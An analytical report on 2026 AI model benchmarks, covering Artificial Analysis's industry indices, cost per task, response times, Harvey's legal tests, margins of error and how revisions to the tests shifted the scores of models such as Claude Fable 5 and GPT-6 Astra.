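A company can also route tasks by difficulty, sending easy ones to the cheaper V4 Pro and hard ones to Fable 5. At the July prices, sending 80% of tasks to V4 Pro would bring the average cost to $0.72 per task, 79% less than using Fable 5 for everything. Quality would hardly suffer if the sorting were accurate, but it is often hard to tell in advance which tasks are difficult.

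Another option is to try V4 Pro on everything and pass only the failures to Fable 5. If a fifth of the tasks fail, the average cost is $0.73 per task. This option depends on a cheap way to find the failures. An automatic check that an account balances costs almost nothing, but having a professional check each task for one minute adds $1 and more than doubles the total.

The Decoder suggests first using a strong model to find out whether AI can do a task at all, then looking for the cheapest model that can do it.

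#### A strong model directing weaker ones

In this arrangement, a strong model plans the work, hands parts of it to cheaper models and combines the results. The cloud database company Upstash describes how to set this up in Claude Code. A user can write a short text file that assigns a cheaper model to a helper agent, or choose a model and effort setting for each stage of a workflow. In a code review, for instance, a cheap model could look for possible problems and an expensive one could decide which of them matter.

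The strong model's share of the work limits the saving. If planning and final assembly account for 30% of what Fable 5 would have cost alone, the bill can't fall by more than 70%. The strong model also has to read the helper models' output, which adds to the cost. If a helper misses an important email, the strong model may never catch the omission.

#### Waiting for prices to fall

A given level of performance usually gets cheaper quickly. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, puts the drop at a factor of 10 to 100 within six to eighteen months. Some of the drop comes from price cuts on existing models. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in the summer of 2026, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. That summer, Google also replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash with a version that had the same general score and cost $0.50 per task instead of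 $0.59.

### Response time

Slow answers are a drawback separate from the price of tokens. Artificial Analysis measures the time a model spends generating its output, and slow tools and human approvals add to that wait.

Time per task already varied widely in June. On the general index, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 1.6 minutes per task, GPT-5.5 (xhigh) took 3.7 and Opus 4.8 (max) took 6.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) took longest, at 13.5 minutes, because it generated more tokens than the larger Opus model.

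On the long office projects in AA-Briefcase, Opus 5 (max) averaged 36 minutes and 103 turns per task, compared with 24 minutes and 55 turns for Opus 4.8 (max). The extra 12 minutes may hold up someone who needs the result before continuing, but not someone who starts the job and goes to a meeting.

When someone has to wait for the result, their time can cost more than the tokens. Fable 5.1 took 7.9 minutes longer per task at max effort than at low effort. At $60 an hour, that wait costs $7.90, while the extra tokens cost $5.26.

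In a live conversation, the delay before the answer begins matters most. Fable 5.1 took almost four minutes to begin answering at max effort, 12 seconds at high and 5 seconds at low. A customer in a support chat won't wait four minutes for a reply, so the max-effort scores on Strategy & Ops are little help in judging the model for that kind of work.

### Costs by December 2026

The leading model became more expensive to run after July. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a cost of $3.76 per task for Fable 5.1 (max), compared with $3.14 for Fable 5. Anthropic had cut the price of stored input by 75%, which saved about $1.40 per task, but Fable 5.1 wrote around 1.7 times as many output tokens.

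Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 at 53 points on the general index. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, so a buyer with no other reason to prefer Fable 5.1 could spend 57% less per task by choosing Astra.

Claude Fable 5.2 (max) took the lead in November with 65 points, at $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per task. The median time for comparable models was 12.9 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.1 (xhigh) had scored 50 at $10.85 per task on nearly the same set of tests. The new model's listed input and output prices were 20% lower, so its cost per task rose entirely because it used more tokens, including 2.5 times as many output tokens.

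DeepSeek also replaced its cheap V4 Pro model in August. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists stored input for the new version at 6 to 12 times the July price, depending on the time of day. In late November, the new version cost $1.77 per task and scored only 23 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek*. The smaller V4.1 Flash (max) was a better buy, scoring 32 points at $0.60 per task. Fable 5.2 cost 44 times as much as V4.1 Flash and scored 33 points more.

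These figures don't show how much costs rose between July and December, because Artificial Analysis also changed the tests. For example, Fable 5.1's token prices stayed the same, but its cost per task at xhigh effort on the general index went from $2.72 on 1 September to $5.98 later that month and $10.85 after the October update.

Longer tasks are a large part of the reason. The June version of the general index didn't include AA-Briefcase, while the late September version gave it a weight of 15%. At $22.30 per task, that test would add about $3.35 to Fable 5's average, which is more than its whole cost per task in June. Costs are therefore only comparable within the same version of an index. A company that asks only short questions will pay far less than $26.54 per task.

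## Does a higher score mean better professional work?

A high score is good evidence that a model is strong in general, but much weaker evidence that it will do a particular profession's work better than another strong model. The best evidence from outside the indices is in law. Claude Fable 5 led the July 2026 Legal Index and also completed more legal assignments than any other model in a separate test by Artificial Analysis. Late in the year, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Legal Index, but nine other models completed more of the assignments.

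### Construct validity

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on AI benchmarks, psychologists developed the idea because they had to test things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. Legal ability can't be observed directly either. Yet *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that AI researchers usually treat a benchmark score and the ability behind it as the same thing. For example, they credit a model with mathematical reasoning if it solves a set of math problems.

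The Legal Index looks like a valid test of legal work, which *Measuring what Matters* calls face validity. Knowing the law, reading long documents and not inventing facts are obviously part of a lawyer's job. But the index has lower content validity, meaning how fully the tasks cover the work. Lawyers spend much of their time producing documents, yet no component requires a finished legal document, and the quarter of the score that covers agentic tasks comes from business projects. In September the index also included a test of customer support in banking, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*.

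Scores should also agree with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and not with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). The six indices have poor discriminant validity because they share so many components. For a buyer, the most useful comparison would be with results on the job, such as how many corrections a senior lawyer makes to each model's drafts. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* reports no such comparison, so the best available check is a test that resembles the work more closely than the index does.

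### Finished legal work in July

Harvey LAB-AA is that kind of test. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, wrote the test's 120 private tasks. Artificial Analysis released the first results on 7 July, the same day as the indices. In one public example, the model gets the contracts and an internal memo from a company acquisition. It has to find the clauses that a change of owner would trigger and write a report for the deal team.

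A task counts as completed only if the work meets every item on a yes-or-no checklist, so work that misses one item gets no credit. Current checklists have 44 to 90 items, with a median of 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

The table shows results from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). The last column is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks completed.

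| Model | Tasks completed | Checklist items met | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (max, with fallback) | 14.2% | 93.6% | $18.90 | $133 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 7.5% | 91.1% | $8.20 | $109 |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | 7.5% | 91.0% | $1.30 | $17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.0% | 90.1% | $11.80 | $236 |

Fable 5 won clearly, which agrees with the Legal Index. Buyers can also learn things about the other models from the test that the index doesn't show. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 for about a sixth of the price. Sonnet 5 took 161 turns per task, two and a half times as many as Fable 5, and completed about a third as many tasks. Thirteen of the 28 models completed no tasks.

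Excluding the cost of checking drafts, Fable 5 costs almost eight times as much per completed task as GLM-5.2. But a lawyer has to check every draft to find the complete ones. If each check takes an hour and costs $120, a completed task costs about $980 with Fable 5 and $1,620 with GLM-5.2. Fable 5 is cheaper whenever checking a draft costs more than about $18.

Incomplete drafts also have some value. On a checklist of 55 items, Fable 5 would miss about 3.5 and GLM-5.2 about 5. A firm that corrects every draft would pay $17.60 more per task for Fable 5 and have one or two fewer omissions to find and fix. That is probably a good deal at a lawyer's hourly rate, but one or two omissions is a much smaller difference than "almost twice as many tasks completed" suggests.

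#### Three runs of the same test

Harvey and Vals AI also ran Harvey's benchmark and got different numbers. Harvey reported 13.3% for Fable 5 in a June post that Backlist's *@harvey* (2026) reproduces. On 1 July, Vals AI ranked Fable 5 first at 11.25% and had Opus 4.8 at 9.58%, according to Vaquill's *claude fable 5 what it means for legal ai*.

Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by eight of the 120 tasks in Artificial Analysis's run and by two in Vals AI's. The two companies used different agent software. Artificial Analysis used one AI judge and rejected files with the wrong name, while Vals AI averaged the verdicts of two judges. Both runs support the claim that Fable 5 was the best model for this work in early July, but the size of its lead differed between them.

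The test also included 17 checklist items that no model could have met, which Harvey later removed, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). Under the pass rule, one impossible item makes the whole task impossible to pass, so up to 17 of the 120 tasks may have been affected. That would have lowered every model's score without necessarily changing the order.

Vaquill also reports that Fable 5 led LegalBench, a test of legal knowledge, with 88.56% of answers correct. The same model finished about one assignment in nine on another legal test. Recalling legal facts has the largest weight in the Legal Index, at 30%.

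A model can also complete a checklist without doing good legal work. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *There is no free benchmark* that lawyers have no agreed measure of a good contract, so two reasonable tests can rank the same drafts differently. To show how much the choice of questions matters, they cite a Thomson Reuters legal research tool that hallucinated on 33% of questions in a test by academics, while the company reported a 10% error rate in its own tests.

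### Why the rankings separated

Fable 5.2 (max) scored 63 on the Legal Index late in 2026, one point ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (high). On the new version of the legal assignments it completed 7.2%. These are selected results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, with the cost per completed task worked out as before:

| Model | Tasks completed | Checklist items met | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
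|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | $7.33 | $35 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | $6.35 | $42 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 11.1% | 91.5% | 0.05 | $1.92 | $17 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | $3.43 | $39 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max, with fallback) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 | $553 |

For this work, the leader of the Legal Index cost over five times as much per task as Astra for Law and finished about a third as many assignments.

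Version 1.1 mainly adds a check for hallucinations. A task now scores zero if the draft contains a false statement that would mislead the reader on a substantive point. Harvey's studies with legal professionals led to the change. When the experts chose between two otherwise thorough drafts, hallucinations were a primary factor. This is the closest link between any of these tests and the judgment of working lawyers.

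The Legal Index's non-hallucination component measures whether a model admits that it can't answer a short question from memory. The new check instead compares a draft with the documents in the case file to find contradictions and invented content. A model could be careful about statutes it can't remember and still misstate a date in the contract it has just read. The new check doesn't cover invented citations to case law, which Artificial Analysis says the index's component measures.

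Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 shows how much the check matters. It met more checklist items than any other model in the top 15 but also had the most hallucinations.

These results warrant caution because the model that checks for hallucinations, GPT-6 Sol, is itself an OpenAI model. The eight OpenAI entries in the top 15 have 0.03 to 0.09 material hallucinations per task, while the seven entries from other developers have 0.36 to 1.68. Artificial Analysis chose this checker after comparing alternatives and found little self-preference among the three models that grade the checklists. The gap may be real, but a checker could also overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

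Vals AI runs the same benchmark without the hallucination check. In its 30 October results, GPT-6 Astra completed 7.08% of tasks and ranked 24th of 33, far behind Meta's Muse Wonder at 23.75%. In Artificial Analysis' version, the two are close, at 8.6% and 10.0%. The hallucination check probably explains much of this discrepancy, although the two companies' software and judges also differ.

Claude models did poorly in both versions. In Vals AI's test, which predates Fable 5.2's release, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 9.17% of tasks at $21.38 per task, while MiMo V2.6 Flash completed 13.33% at $0.09. A strict OpenAI checker therefore doesn't fully explain Claude's weak results in finished legal work.

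### Medicine and finance

In medicine, the available evidence is about types of test more than particular models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, not including Fable 5, on 19 medical benchmarks with checkable answers, such as exam questions and dose calculations. It then gave some of these models open-ended tasks, including answering patients and explaining a diagnosis, and used other AI models to grade the results.

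Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable questions and eighth on the open-ended tasks. GPT-5.2 went from fifth to first. Eight models appear in both tables of leading results, and their order in one has almost no relationship to their order in the other (the rank correlation is −0.14, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). Among strong models, then, a slightly higher score on medical questions didn't predict better open-ended answers. Medical knowledge may still help with open-ended work, since all eight models were already among the best at the checkable questions, with similar scores, and larger models generally did better than small ones.

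The judges may have affected this result too. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, helped grade nearly all the open-ended tasks, and three of the top four models there also came from OpenAI.

The Healthcare & Medical Index leans toward questions with checkable answers. Artificial Analysis also runs HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, in which a model replies to health conversations and an AI model grades the replies, but the index includes neither.

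There is less evidence about finance. Surge AI tests models on professional spreadsheets in GDP.xlsx, which includes financial models as well as laboratory and engineering workbooks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports scores of 38.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 30.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 29.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1, which led the general index when it came out in September, scored 23.1%. The comparison is loose because the models came out at different times and only some of the workbooks are financial. Still, a finance team that works mainly in spreadsheets would have had good reason to try the cheaper Claude models first.

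### Blind votes and customers' own tests

Arena's blind user votes also support Fable 5's July lead. On 7 July, it ranked first in all three main categories. In the agent category, it scored 16.58% above the average model, compared with 8.66% for GPT-5.5 and 6.62% for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder.

These votes are useful because they share no questions or judges with the indices. But they record what users prefer, and a user may not notice an error that a lawyer or accountant would catch. Arena's rankings have also been open to gaming. Guha and colleagues describe an analysis showing that some developers could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best one. Nothing suggests this explains Fable 5's lead, which also appeared in tests that didn't rely on user votes.

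Hebbia, which makes research software for investment firms and banks, compared Fable 5 with the model it would replace. Fable 5's accuracy on questions about financial documents was about 20% higher in relative terms, the largest gain Hebbia's researcher had seen from any new model, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026). The article doesn't give the starting accuracy, so the gain could be from 50% to 60%, for example, or from 75% to 90%. Fable 5 cited the right passage about as often as the older model, so the researcher thinks the gain came from understanding the evidence better.

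Hebbia's test is closer to real financial work than anything in the Finance & Accounting Index because part of it runs inside the company's own software with its own tools. Its value as evidence is limited, though, because Anthropic published the result to promote the model and Hebbia is a customer. The test also compared Fable 5 with the model it was replacing, so it shows that Fable 5 was an improvement for Hebbia but not that it beat GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2.

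According to an article in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* series, the previous Opus model scored about 10% on the hardest part of Cognition's FrontierCode, and Fable 5 scored about 30%. Cognition's engineers first suspected a bug, then found that the model was also better in their daily work. The series' article on Cursor reports that the company wrote its own test because public scores had stopped matching what developers thought of new models. Fable 5 did well on that test, but Cursor's reason for writing it is evidence that public benchmarks can mislead.

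### Is O*NET the wrong starting point?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, objects to the basis of indices like these. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to build a general benchmark on O*NET's occupations or on each industry's share of the economy. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors where the strongest models bring the highest returns. Their benchmark therefore covers 11 fields, including chip design, quantitative trading, finance and law, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

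This is a reasonable argument for someone tracking the progress of the best models. It is less convincing for an accounting firm, which needs a model that is good at accounting regardless of how much AI revenue the profession generates. A narrower version of the objection does apply within a field, because weighting capabilities by how often tasks need them gives little importance to work that is rare but expensive to get wrong.

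Tests based on O*NET can rank models differently. Agents' Last Exam takes its 55 fields from O*NET too, but GPT-5.5 took the first two places there, each with different agent software, and Fable 5 came third, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. The choice of tasks, the agent software and Fable 5's safety filters all affect the order.

The results of GDPx are a stronger challenge to the indices than the argument about O*NET. The best model scored only 12%, and different models led in different fields:

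- Claude Opus 5.5 was best at chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading.
- Gemini 4 Carbon was best at biology and narrowly best at software engineering.
- GPT-6 Astra was best at materials science and at AI research that could speed up AI development.

In July, by contrast, one model led all six industry indices. Tests written separately for each field seem to reveal differences that indices with shared components don't. But some of the differences come from safety filters. Kan and colleagues think weaker filters probably explain Gemini's lead in biology, and say that filters lowered the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

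GDPx doesn't offer a better ranking for finance and law, the two professions it shares most directly with the indices. Its tasks in both are so hard that nearly every model scored zero, and a bank or law firm therefore can't use the scores to choose between them. Kan and colleagues support their overall ranking mainly by saying that it matches their own impression of the models.

### How well would a professional do?

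Artificial Analysis doesn't give a human score for most of the components, so readers can't tell whether a score of 60 is above or below what professionals would score on the same test.

A task graded with one of Harvey's checklists counts as complete only if every item is met. A lawyer who met 98% of the items, with mistakes spread at random, would complete only about 33% of tasks with a 55-item checklist, and one who met 99% would complete about 58%. Artificial Analysis wrote in July that the best model left about 86% of legal deliverables incomplete. Without a test of real lawyers, nobody knows how far a 14.2% completion rate is from professional work.

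Comparisons with human scores, where they exist, need care. On GPQA Diamond, a science test that counted toward the Engineering Index in September, experts with PhDs answer 65% of questions correctly, while skilled people from other fields answer 34% correctly even with web access. Fable 5 scores 93% with its fallback, but that doesn't make it a better scientist than the experts, because research involves much more than answering such questions.

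Fable 5 had a rating of 1818 on the June version of GDPval-AA, where 1000 represented human experts. That gap would mean that the AI judges preferred its work to an expert's about 99% of the time. But it fully passed only 3% of the office tasks in AA-Briefcase, so the judges in GDPval-AA were probably rewarding something other than complete and correct work.

A fairer comparison gives people and AI the same assignments. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* describes an earlier Vals AI study that did this for law. A control group of lawyers, called the "lawyer baseline", did seven tasks, including redlining and document summaries. Vendors took part voluntarily and could withdraw after seeing their results, though the study would disclose any withdrawal.

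The missing human scores don't affect the order of the models, so a buyer who has already decided to use AI can choose between two models without them. Human scores do matter to a buyer deciding whether a model's work needs a full review, or whether to use AI for the task at all.

### How large a gap is meaningful?

Artificial Analysis publishes margins of error for some components but not for the industry indices. Some other composite scores do have margins of error. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, for instance, describes a general capability index that gives each model a range with a 90% probability of containing its true score.

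The number of questions in each component gives a rough margin of error for the Legal Index. Chance in the choice of questions could move a model's score by about 1.3 points through legal knowledge and 0.9 through non-hallucination. GDP.pdf, with only 100 tasks, could add almost as much. These errors partly cancel, so the combined margin is about 2 points either way. The margin on the gap between two models would be similar if the models shared about half of this error, and larger if they shared less.

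Margins of error are a good reason to ignore small differences at the top of the table, such as Fable 5.2's one-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon on the Legal Index. They don't undermine the main July result, because the 12-point gap between Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on Strategy & Ops that month is far too large to be chance.

Closer tests of professional work have wider margins because each task takes so much effort to write. On Harvey LAB-AA in July, Fable 5 completed 17 tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 9. How convincing this is depends on whether they completed the same ones:

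- If Fable 5 completed all 9 of Opus's tasks and 8 more, two equally good models would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.
- If they completed entirely different tasks, it would happen about 17% of the time.

Artificial Analysis hasn't published which case is closer to the truth. On the later Vals AI board, the standard error near the top is about 4 points, so the first four models, which scored between 23.33% and 27.08%, are effectively tied. A law firm that relies on the Vals board instead of Artificial Analysis's index gets a test closer to its own work but a less precise score.

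Neither kind of margin measures consistency. A model that averages 90% might get the same nine questions in ten right every time, or a different nine each time. Professionals would find the second much harder to work with. Artificial Analysis measures consistency in AA-AnalystAgent, a data analysis test that isn't in the indices. A question counts only if the model gets it right in all five attempts, so a model with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt would score 59%.

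### Do benchmarks understate Fable 5?

Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI in the newsletter One Useful Thing, argues that current benchmarks can't capture how much better a model like Fable 5 is. The Decoder replied in July that no evidence supported his claim.

A benchmark can hide an improvement by being too easy or by averaging results. AA-Briefcase wasn't too easy, since Fable 5 had plenty of room to do better on it, but Mollick has a point about averaging. On the same drafts, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 2.5 percentage points on Harvey's checklist items but completed almost twice as many tasks. An index that averages partial results can make a difference look small even when it matters a great deal to someone who needs finished work.

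Mollick's examples involve long projects the model carries out alone. In One Useful Thing's *what it feels like to work with mythos*, Fable made a map that required hundreds of small judgments, without asking about any of them. The indices would miss some of this ability. AA-Briefcase comes closest to measuring it, but it starts each task afresh, so it doesn't test whether a model can keep a project on course for weeks.

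The map also shows why a more independent model isn't always better for professional work. Mollick couldn't see how Fable had made its choices, and called the result "the ultimate black box". He could ask for changes at the end, which is good enough for a map. An auditor signing off on accounts would need to retrace the choices behind the figures, and none of the indices measure the time that takes.

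## How long did the lead last, and how did changes to the tests alter the scores?

Claude Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's general score, for 45 days. Claude Opus 5 passed Fable 5 on 24 July 2026, 17 days after the industry indices came out. By late September, Claude Opus 5.5 led in healthcare too. Fable 5's general score dropped from 60 to 50 over the summer, but only because Artificial Analysis changed the tests.

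### Who led after July

Because the index pages keep changing, the leaders of the industry indices are on record only for certain dates:

| Date (2026) | Index | First place | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | All six | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 |
| 26 September | Healthcare & Medical | Claude Opus 5.5 (61) | Claude Fable 5.1 (58) |
| 28 October | Healthcare & Medical | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (54) |
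| 28 October | Finance & Accounting | Claude Opus 5.5 (59) | GPT-6 Astra (57) |
| 16 November | Legal | Claude Fable 5.2 (63) | Gemini 4 Carbon (62) |
| 18 November | Economics | Claude Fable 5.2 (67) | – |

Fable 5.2 took all three listed places in Economics, so no other model is on record there. Artificial Analysis also listed Opus 5.5 as the leader in Strategy & Ops at some point after its release in September.

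The Intelligence Index has a more complete record, but it is a different measure and gives much more weight to coding and science:

| Date (2026) | Version | First place | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 (60) | GPT-5.6 Sol (59) |
| 24 July | 4.1 | Claude Opus 5 (61) | Claude Fable 5 (60) |
| 4 September | 4.2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
| September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (53) | Claude Opus 5 (51) |
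| 27 October | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | GPT-6 Astra (57) |
| November | 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | GPT-6.2 Astra |

Opus 5 took first place from Fable 5 by scoring slightly higher on the same tests. Artificial Analysis called the two "effectively tied". Opus 5 was clearly better at office work, leading by 146 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, but it was weaker on factual knowledge.

For that reason, Opus 5 may not have passed Fable 5 on every industry index. At the September weights, Opus 5's lead on AA-Briefcase would give it an advantage of at most 1.8 points on the Legal Index. Fable 5 would have stayed ahead on that index if its accuracy on the law questions was about 5 percentage points higher than Opus 5's and the two models otherwise scored the same.

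Customers could use Fable 5 for only about 26 of its 45 days in first place, because Anthropic withdrew it from 12 June to 1 July.

Earlier models held the lead for longer. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its own general index for about a year after March 2023, and that OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. On that index, Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April, scored 161.3. The margins of error are several points wide, so the two models were tied, and Fable 5's lead in June depended partly on which organization's index was used.

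Anthropic stayed in first place much longer than any one of its models did. At every date in the two tables, one of its models was first or tied for first.

### The same models under different tests

Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Intelligence Index in June, and Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis replaced most of the tests with harder ones, so the similar scores don't mean that the best model hardly improved in five months.

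Models that the company scored under more than one version show how much of a change comes from the tests:

| Model | Version 4.1 (June and July) | Version 4.3 (September) | Version 5 (from October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 61 | 51 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 60 | 50 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 59 | 47 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | 55 | 42 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 51 | 38 | – |
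| GPT-6 Astra (max) | – | 53 | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | – | 53 | 49 |

Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 can be compared through Fable 5.1, which was 3 points ahead of Fable 5 in September and 16 points behind Fable 5.2 on the later tests. Adding the two gaps gives an improvement of about 19 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. This figure is rough, since a point isn't worth the same in each version, but it is far closer to the truth than 0.1.

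The changes to the tests affected models differently, so old scores can't be converted to new ones by subtracting a fixed number. Between versions 4.1 and 4.3, the two Claude models each lost 10 points, while the cheaper Terra and Luna each lost 13. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had been tied at 53, but in October new tests raised Astra's score and lowered Fable's, putting Astra 8 points ahead.

Two changes to the tests seem to explain that split. Version 5 dropped SciCode, a coding test on which Fable 5.1 had beaten Astra, according to Artificial Analysis. It also added Terminal-Bench-Science, where Astra had the highest score of any model. Raschka warns on his website against comparing scores across versions, because the differences reflect changes in both the tests and the models.

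A new grader can change scores even when the questions stay the same. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched graders on 6 August and updated one other test, most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Opus 5's score rose from 61 in late July to 63.

Elo ratings change too, because they depend on which other models are in the comparison. Fable 5's rating on GDPval-AA v2 fell from 1818 in mid-June to 1760 a month later, though the test version hadn't changed. Old scores on the general index don't drift this way, because the index uses frozen ratings.

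Anthropic also changed Fable 5's safety filters in July and August, so any test that Artificial Analysis ran after that measured a slightly different service.

### How the industry indices changed

Artificial Analysis announced version 1.1 of the industry indices on 14 September, and Artificial Analysis' *Methodik der Fähigkeitsindizes*, the German edition of its methodology, gave the weights a day later. By 28 October, the day after version 5 of the general index came out, the company had changed them again. This table has the September weights in percent, followed by the new weight where it changed:

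| Capability | Finance & Accounting | Strategy & Ops | Legal | Healthcare & Medical | Engineering | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field knowledge | 30 → 25 | 30 → 25 | 35 → 30 | 30 → 25 | 35 → 30 | 35 → 30 |
| Non-hallucination | 5 → 15 | 0 → 5 | 10 → 15 | 10 | – | – |
| Agentic knowledge work | 30 | 35 → 30 | 25 | 25 | 20 → 15 | 25 → 30 |
| Reasoning | 20 → 15 | – | 15 | 10 | 30 → 20 | 35 → 25 |
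| Agentic tool use | 10 | 30 → 35 | 5 | 10 → 15 | – | – |
| Long documents or records | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | – | 5 → 15 |
| Science | – | – | – | – | 0 → 20 | – |
| Coding and terminal use | – | – | – | – | 15 | – |

Part of the shift in Engineering comes from reclassifying the physics test CritPt, which counted as reasoning in September. A revised version now counts as science.

The biggest change for buyers is in Finance, where the weight on non-hallucination tripled. The model in the earlier example gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 30. At the September weights, guessing on those 30 would raise its Finance score if more than 10 guesses were right. Now guessing on them would lower its score even if all 30 were right.

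This would hurt a model like Opus 5, whose hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 50%, 14 points higher than Opus 4.8's. If the rates on business questions were similar, the difference would lower Opus 5's score relative to Opus 4.8's by 0.7 points at the September weight and by 2.1 points at the current one.

In Economics, 10 points of weight moved from reasoning to long documents. Artificial Analysis reported in October that Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, the current reasoning test, and that no model passed more than 33% of GDP.pdf, the document test. Moving 10 points of weight from the first test to the second would therefore lower Opus 5.5's Economics score by at least 3.5 points.

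Artificial Analysis changed the tests behind these capabilities at the same time. It removed GDPval-AA and AA-LCR, and replaced Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience with revised versions. The new AA-Omniscience made little difference to most models' net scores. The average score fell by 2 points, but the median change was 0.6.

#### Healthcare before and after

Opus 5.5 led the Healthcare & Medical Index before and after these changes, but its score fell from 61 to 58. The new weights can't explain much of the drop. Only five points of weight moved, from medical knowledge to tool use, so losing 3 points that way would require Opus 5.5 to score about 60 points lower on tool use than on medical knowledge. Most of the drop must come from the new tests or how the company grades them.

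MLCR-AA, the test on patient records, may have contributed. Its current panel of judges includes GPT-6.1 Sol, which Artificial Analysis first covered on 29 September, so the company must have changed the panel after it published the score of 61, but possibly not until after October.

Fable 5.1 lost more ground than Opus 5.5. It scored 58 in September, but in October it wasn't among the top three entries, the lowest of which scored 54. The release of Sonnet 5.5 between the two dates explains some of its fall in the ranking. But a new competitor can't lower another model's score, so the loss of at least 4 points came from changes to the tests.

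#### The missing July weights

Neither the September methodology nor the current one gives the original July weights. Without them, nobody outside the company can work out how much the September update changed the scores.

Artificial Analysis's short descriptions of the indices give some idea of what version 1.1 changed. In early August, the Finance description didn't include tool use or non-hallucination, and the Healthcare one didn't include long patient records. By 26 September, the descriptions included all of these. The Engineering and Economics descriptions were the same on both dates, so version 1.1 probably changed those two indices less.

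### Why Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests

The company released eight updates to the general index between the July launch and early December. It updates the index mainly because its tests saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

A saturated test still counts toward a score but hardly affects the ranking. GPQA Diamond, the science test on which Fable 5 scored 93%, had a weight of 6% in June. If a rival scored 90%, the test would give Fable 5 an advantage of less than 0.2 points in the overall score. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June and GPQA Diamond on 4 September, both because they were saturated.

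Opus 5 scored 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in July and 49% on the harder version 4.0 in September. Terminal-Bench has a 10% weight in the general score, so that change alone lowered Opus 5's general score by 4 points.

Even very hard tests don't stay hard for long. The best score on the CritPt physics problems was 11.6% in January. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved 72% of the revised version, which left out the 30 easiest problems. It could run code, which the January models couldn't, so not all of the improvement is in physics.

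The company also wants to make the index harder to game. Private tests made up about 20% of the general index in June, 40% in early September, 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5. Some updates only corrected mistakes in the tests.

#### Harder tests and the gap to open-weights models

Harder tests can greatly change the measured gap between models. Under version 4.3, the best open-weights model was 3 points behind the leader. Under version 5, the best open-weights model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trailed Opus 5.5 by 12 points, although Moonshot AI hadn't yet released its weights.

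Almost 7 of those 12 points come from Terminal-Bench-Science, where Kimi was 25 percentage points behind Opus 5.5, and HLE-Diamond, where it was 31 behind. But Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The old tests may have missed a real weakness in science and expert knowledge, but a customer who needs neither has no reason to think Kimi got worse in October.

HLE-Diamond is in five of the six industry indices, so this weakness affects them as well. A 31-point deficit on the test lowers Kimi's score by almost 8 points in Economics and nearly 5 in Legal.

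#### Is the timing a problem?

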